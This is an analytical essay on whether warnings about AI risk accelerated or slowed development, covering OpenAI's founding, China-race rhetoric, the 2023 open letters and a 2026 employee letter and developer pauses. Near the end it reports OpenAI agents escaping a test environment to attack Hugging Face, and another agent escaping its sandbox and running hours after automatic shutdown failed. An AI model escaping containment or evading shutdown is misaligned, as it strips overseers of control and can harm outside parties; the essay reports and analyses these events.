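Demanding control of a company is better evidence than founding one of whether a founder acts from ambition or fear, but it is still weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of founders who act mainly from ambition would demand control, and that 40% of those who act mainly from fear would too, because they don't trust anybody else with AGI. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, a demand for control would make ambition only twice as likely as fear. Refusing to share control even with people the founder considers just as careful would be stronger evidence of ambition. Musk came close to that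 in 2017, when he was negotiating with colleagues he had chosen and praised.

The founders also had opportunities to join forces. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. In November 2023, while Altman was out of his job, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger. Both had said for years that a race was dangerous, and a merger would have left one fewer company in it. The talks ended without a deal, Altman returned, and the two companies still compete.

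## Whether warnings about AI sped up or slowed its development

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had been warning for most of two decades that a superintelligence might kill everyone. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get its first funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The remark suited Altman because it made a persistent critic partly responsible for OpenAI. But some of it is true, since Yudkowsky did introduce Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel.

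### How a warning could speed AI up

*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum post that takes Altman's remark as evidence, suggests that this could happen because talk of doom and work on more capable AI help each other spread. The post compares this to the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which depends on both cats and rodents because it breeds in cats and gets into them through the rodents they eat.

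Engineers who hear that AI might end the world may go to work on it because they find the problem fascinating or decide that somebody will build it anyway. Investors may conclude that anything so powerful must be worth a fortune. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur replying that a machine strong enough to kill everyone is "certainly also strong enough to make us billionaires". The people who gave the warnings also gain attention when AI improves. Yudkowsky had written about the danger for many years, but he got an article in *Time* and a TED talk only after AI had advanced greatly.

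There are examples of the first two effects. Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis described the danger to him over lunch. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Coxon specialised in training new models on vast amounts of data, so his concern about safety led him to a job making a careful company's AI more powerful.

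The evidence about attention is weaker, because people would listen more to warnings as AI became more capable even if the warnings had never led anyone to build anything.

Warnings about AI may speed up its development because it is hard to describe the danger without also describing the potential benefits. An AI that could overpower humanity could presumably also cure diseases and run companies. Biologists who heard that mirror bacteria might kill most living things had no similar temptation to build them, because nobody expected to get rich from them.

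The founders could also accept what a warning implied about AI's power and ignore the advice that came with it. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI models much larger. They are recalling private conversations with people they now oppose. But if they are right, at least three founders heard both the warning and the advice in person and went on to build AI anyway.

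### Profit, and the cost of silence

The most common reply to the claim that warnings sped up AI is that AI companies would have appeared anyway because AI makes money. Some of the biggest investors in AI never believed the warnings. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical and answered "more hysterical". His company still spent heavily on AI. Self-driving cars also attracted billions of dollars, though hardly anyone considered them a threat to human survival.

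Profit explains investment in AI in the 2020s much better than it does in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously and DeepMind needed to find one who did. Warnings about AI could therefore have mattered a lot in the early years and very little since. Several commenters on the *Toxoplasma* post take roughly this view.

Another commenter argued that if nobody had warned about AI, companies would still have built it, perhaps a little later, and nobody would have prepared for the danger. People who feared AI could have tried to discourage investors by calling it useless, but the commenter thought this would be too obvious a lie to work.

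A third commenter thought that blaming the people who first described a danger was like blaming Einstein's 1905 work on relativity for Hiroshima. Even the effects of his 1939 letter to Roosevelt are hard to trace. The commenter suggested that without military involvement, Enrico Fermi might have published his results on graphite, which can be used to build a reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out, so Germany might have got further if there had been less alarm about the bomb.

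The amount of safety research done before AGI arrives also matters, not just the date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would have arrived in 2035 without the warnings, after five years of serious safety research, but arrives in 2032 with them, after twelve years. The warnings then sped AI up by three years and still left people better prepared. If they had added only one year of research, they would probably have done harm.

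### Would OpenAI have existed anyway?

OpenAI is the strongest case for the claim that warnings sped AI up. Two of its founders had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the company went on to release ChatGPT, which set off a rush of spending across the industry. To estimate how much the warnings contributed, one needs to know how likely it is that OpenAI depended on them, and how long others would have taken to do what OpenAI did:

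Expected speed-up = chance that OpenAI depended on the warnings × time others would have needed to catch up

The table shows the results for some invented values.

| Chance that OpenAI depended on the warnings | Others catch up in 6 months | Others catch up in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 5 months | 29 months |

The founders' emails are evidence only about whether OpenAI would have been founded without the warnings. They suggest that it probably would not have been, but this is not certain, because Altman's first proposal to Musk was about Google developing advanced AI first and did not mention extinction. Someone who disliked Google's power might have started a rival laboratory without reading Bostrom.

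It is harder to say how quickly others would have caught up. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and Google had far more money and computers than OpenAI. By 2021 it also had a chatbot, LaMDA, but it did not offer a chatbot to the general public until after ChatGPT had become popular. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude months before ChatGPT came out and held it back. This is limited evidence that others were close behind, because Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and the company might not have existed without it.

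OpenAI therefore seems to have had more influence on when companies released chatbots, and on when their rivals panicked, than on the basic discoveries. But it did bet early and heavily on very large models, which others might have been slower to do. One commenter on the *Toxoplasma* post doubted that OpenAI's work was pivotal, while another thought it had sped AI up and made it harder for developers to coordinate. OpenAI could have made coordination harder even if it did not change the date of AGI, because a halt would require the agreement of one more company.

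Google's internal records could be better evidence on this question than any founder's diary. They would show how much computing power the company planned to give language models before OpenAI's main releases, and whether it revised those plans within weeks of each one. If the plans barely changed, OpenAI's influence was small. It would also help to know what OpenAI's first researchers planned to do before they heard from Altman. Several had well-paid offers elsewhere, so without OpenAI they might have done similar work for Google.

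### Talk of a race with China

Warnings that China might win an AI race are stories about a rival, so they make stopping look like surrender.

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of describing AI development as a race from the dangers of an actual race and of someone winning it. The description alone can do harm, because it makes cooperation look naive and safety work look like a delay. It can also start a race by giving each side a reason to act first.

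The most influential account of such a race came six years later, in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that AI systems could then do a decade's worth of AI research in about a year. He wrote that the first country to get superintelligence would have an overwhelming military advantage, and that security at American laboratories was so poor that they were in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. He expected the American government to take charge of the work, much as it had with the atomic bomb.

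Aschenbrenner worried about losing control of AI, and argued that America needed a comfortable lead so that it could slow down at the dangerous moment. A lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would leave time to stop and fix a safety problem. This argument gives the leading country a reason to hurry now so that it can be careful later, but it also gives the country behind a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if people believed him, though he may have founded it because he believed the argument himself.

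That November a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. There is no good way to tell whether Aschenbrenner's essay influenced it. The same month, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told an audience at Harvard that a lead of even a few months could be a profound advantage, and that America was falling behind. Six months earlier, as Obsolete notes, he had put America two or three years ahead, which was also consistent with his recommendation to race.

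In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China had been racing to build superintelligence, and that Americans who acted as if it had been could cause such a race. Chinese companies were competing to build good AI models and China's government wanted to lead in AI, but a country can do both without staking its future on being the first to build a machine more capable than people. In practice, ordinary competition in AI is hard to separate from a race to superintelligence, because the same laboratories and chips serve both.

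*Against racing to AGI* challenges the race on grounds of self-interest, so its argument does not depend on what China wants. It claims that people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives.

Fear of China still limits what American developers will propose. In his November essay, Amodei argued against a pause partly because of the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first. In September, after meeting Xi Jinping and agreeing to share information about AI's dangers, President Trump told reporters that America would not be "putting on brakes". His reason, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), was that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. Aschenbrenner had wanted a lead so that America could slow down, but Trump treated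 the lead as a reason not to slow down.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think AI companies warn of extinction because the warnings help their business. A product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors, and rules written to prevent catastrophe may keep out smaller competitors. Critics on the left made this charge popular, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of it.

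The charge resurfaced in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios, Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

Obsolete reviewed the public statements of the heads of the largest technology companies in late 2024 and found that Musk was the only one who had explicitly called AI an extinction risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, had compared the technology to a microwave oven. This suggests that fear of extinction is not good for business, since the people with the most to gain would probably talk about it most if it were.

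Altman's warnings also mostly softened after he had an AI company to sell, which counts against the idea that they were a sales pitch. He wrote his blog post about the threat to humanity's existence before he had the company. In his May 2023 testimony to Congress, he left that threat out and spoke of privacy, disinformation and jobs, although he signed a statement about extinction two weeks later. By that November he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and in a long essay in 2024 he did not mention the possibility. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a binding safety law that California considered in 2024, which similarly counts against the suspicion about regulation.

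Hubinger's warning would also have been strange as advertising, since he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, wrote that all the AI employees he knew who had signed that July's letter were sincere. He suspected that people look for hidden motives partly to avoid the disturbing thought that the signers mean it.

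Caution can nevertheless be good for business. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He offers this as evidence that Anthropic improves its rivals. It is also evidence that a reputation for safety helps a company hire people who make its models better. Critics who call the warnings marketing mostly question their sincerity, but a sincere warning could still attract money and talent.

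### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No frontier developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded xAI.

In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing required little of them, because the statement did not call for a halt to AI development. The same month, OpenAI explained in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was building the technology because it expected a much better world as a result and thought that trying to stop superintelligence would be difficult and risky.

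The letters had more effect on governments than on laboratories. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test AI models. The letters probably did not slow the training of any model.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period had little ability to deceive people or carry out attacks. Studying their dangers, he writes, would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research on models, but it applies less well to laws, inspections and agreements between countries, which take years to prepare and don't require a dangerous model to study.

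### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

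A day later more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 stayed anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count of early signatures by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

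| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are small, though many of the signers were senior and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Almost nobody from Musk's company signed.

The letter contains no vivid scenario. Nate Soares complained that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's problems with misbehaving AI models or machines that cover the continents with factories and crush humanity. He thought the signers meant the second but expected readers to understand the first. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it let more people sign. If so, the letter gained more support inside the companies than any other warning partly because it didn't describe the catastrophe.

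Some signers were blunter when writing for themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a "deadly race" in which nobody would stop alone. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both men were still helping to build AI, and Thompson observed that most people who write such things then go back to work and build more powerful AI.

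### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work by the time the letter appeared. On 20 July it discovered that a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and was attacking the AI company Hugging Face. It paused training for two weeks. In August it found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

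The slowdown was short. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after raising the alarm about it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model was so popular that the company ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan. In those five weeks OpenAI may have fixed whatever had worried it, but it was also under obvious commercial pressure to finish.

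Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post got more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million.

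Lichtenberg suggests that by September many Americans were already angry about AI data centres and their effect on electricity bills, which made them more willing to listen. He also describes an *availability cascade*, in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, and so more people repeat it. Because a cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, Coxon's huge audience is not evidence that he was right.

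The warnings' possible effects depended on who heard them. In 2015, warnings about superintelligence reached a few rich men who could found a laboratory. In 2026, they reached voters and politicians, who could not build AI but could restrict it. Cruz, who had earlier made the marketing charge, now called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders worked on a bill to pause development.

Amodei published his first essay on pacing that same week. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits next, and then governments around the world. Altman backed the call for a slowdown. But competitors who agree to produce less can break competition law, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*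 (2026) reports that talk of slowing down together had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Carroll announced that the company had also stopped running them (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

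On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Marketing is a less likely motive because new shareholders tend not to welcome delays, though investors may also like a company that looks responsible.

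The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. OpenAI's suggested measure is *perplexity*, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki had called for such limits a week earlier.

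Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but trial-and-error training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the abilities that mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) identifies larger gaps. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it, so their proposal does not yet restrain anyone.

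### How much time the delay bought

Amodei called a six-week delay for Anthropic "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

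The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delayed only one stage of one model's development. Its researchers kept looking for better methods during the delay, and other companies did not stop. A six-week delay could use up half of a company's lead over its competitors while slowing AI development overall by only a few days.

Lifland's group found that waiting periods would do more, provided that they applied throughout the period when AI was speeding up its own development:

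| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The group is not neutral, since it wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Its estimate also leaves out the delay's stated purpose. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its AI model much harder to steal, that benefit does not depend on how many days later dangerous AI arrives.

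Even the longer waiting period is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland thinks many years would be needed, which is longer than America's lead over China, so he sees no way to get them without an international agreement. On this view, developers' voluntary restraint matters mainly as practice for a slowdown that governments would have to enforce.

### Stories or incidents?

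Some of the same people were behind the 2023 letters and the restraint of 2026, and both concerned much the same catastrophe. Developers had known the scenario for years, but by 2026 parts of it had begun to happen.

| What developers did | The reason they gave | Was it an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| No pause after the 2023 letters | A pause would be useless or unworkable | No |
| OpenAI's pause, July 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face | Yes, its own |
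| Slower work on Astra, August | Tests of the model's hacking ability | No, a test result |
| OpenAI's pause, September | The escape of 20 September | Yes, its own |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Time for security and alignment | No |

OpenAI seems to have paused in response to the incidents. Both pauses came within days of the company discovering that its agents had escaped, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results had added urgency to its work. The company also tied the length of its September pause to fixing the fault, a condition for resuming that a general fear of superintelligence would not have provided.

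Anthropic's Amodei cited two reasons for changing his mind in September, the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI had begun to improve AI. He admitted that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, and used his botnet scenario to explain why it should still frighten people. The attack was important because of the scenario, which it also made believable, so it would be difficult to say which of them moved him.

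Older scenarios may also have influenced developers through rules written in advance. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because its safety framework required it to. It first published that framework in 2023, when no model was close to the "critical" level, so someone had to imagine a dangerous hacking model before one existed. Without the rule, OpenAI might have seen the same test results as good news about a product.

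Besides the incidents, the public had turned against data centres since 2023, politicians were threatening new laws, and the models had become good enough for safety researchers to learn from. One researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety research. He did so because he thought extra time was now worth more, not because he had become more afraid.

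It probably also mattered whose AI had failed. In 2015, OpenAI's founders had a reason to enter the field because they feared what Google might build, whereas an escape from OpenAI's own sandbox gave the company a reason to stop. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and mentioned that milder incidents had already occurred, including at Anthropic. Anthropic could instead have taken the escape as proof that a reckless rival had to be beaten.
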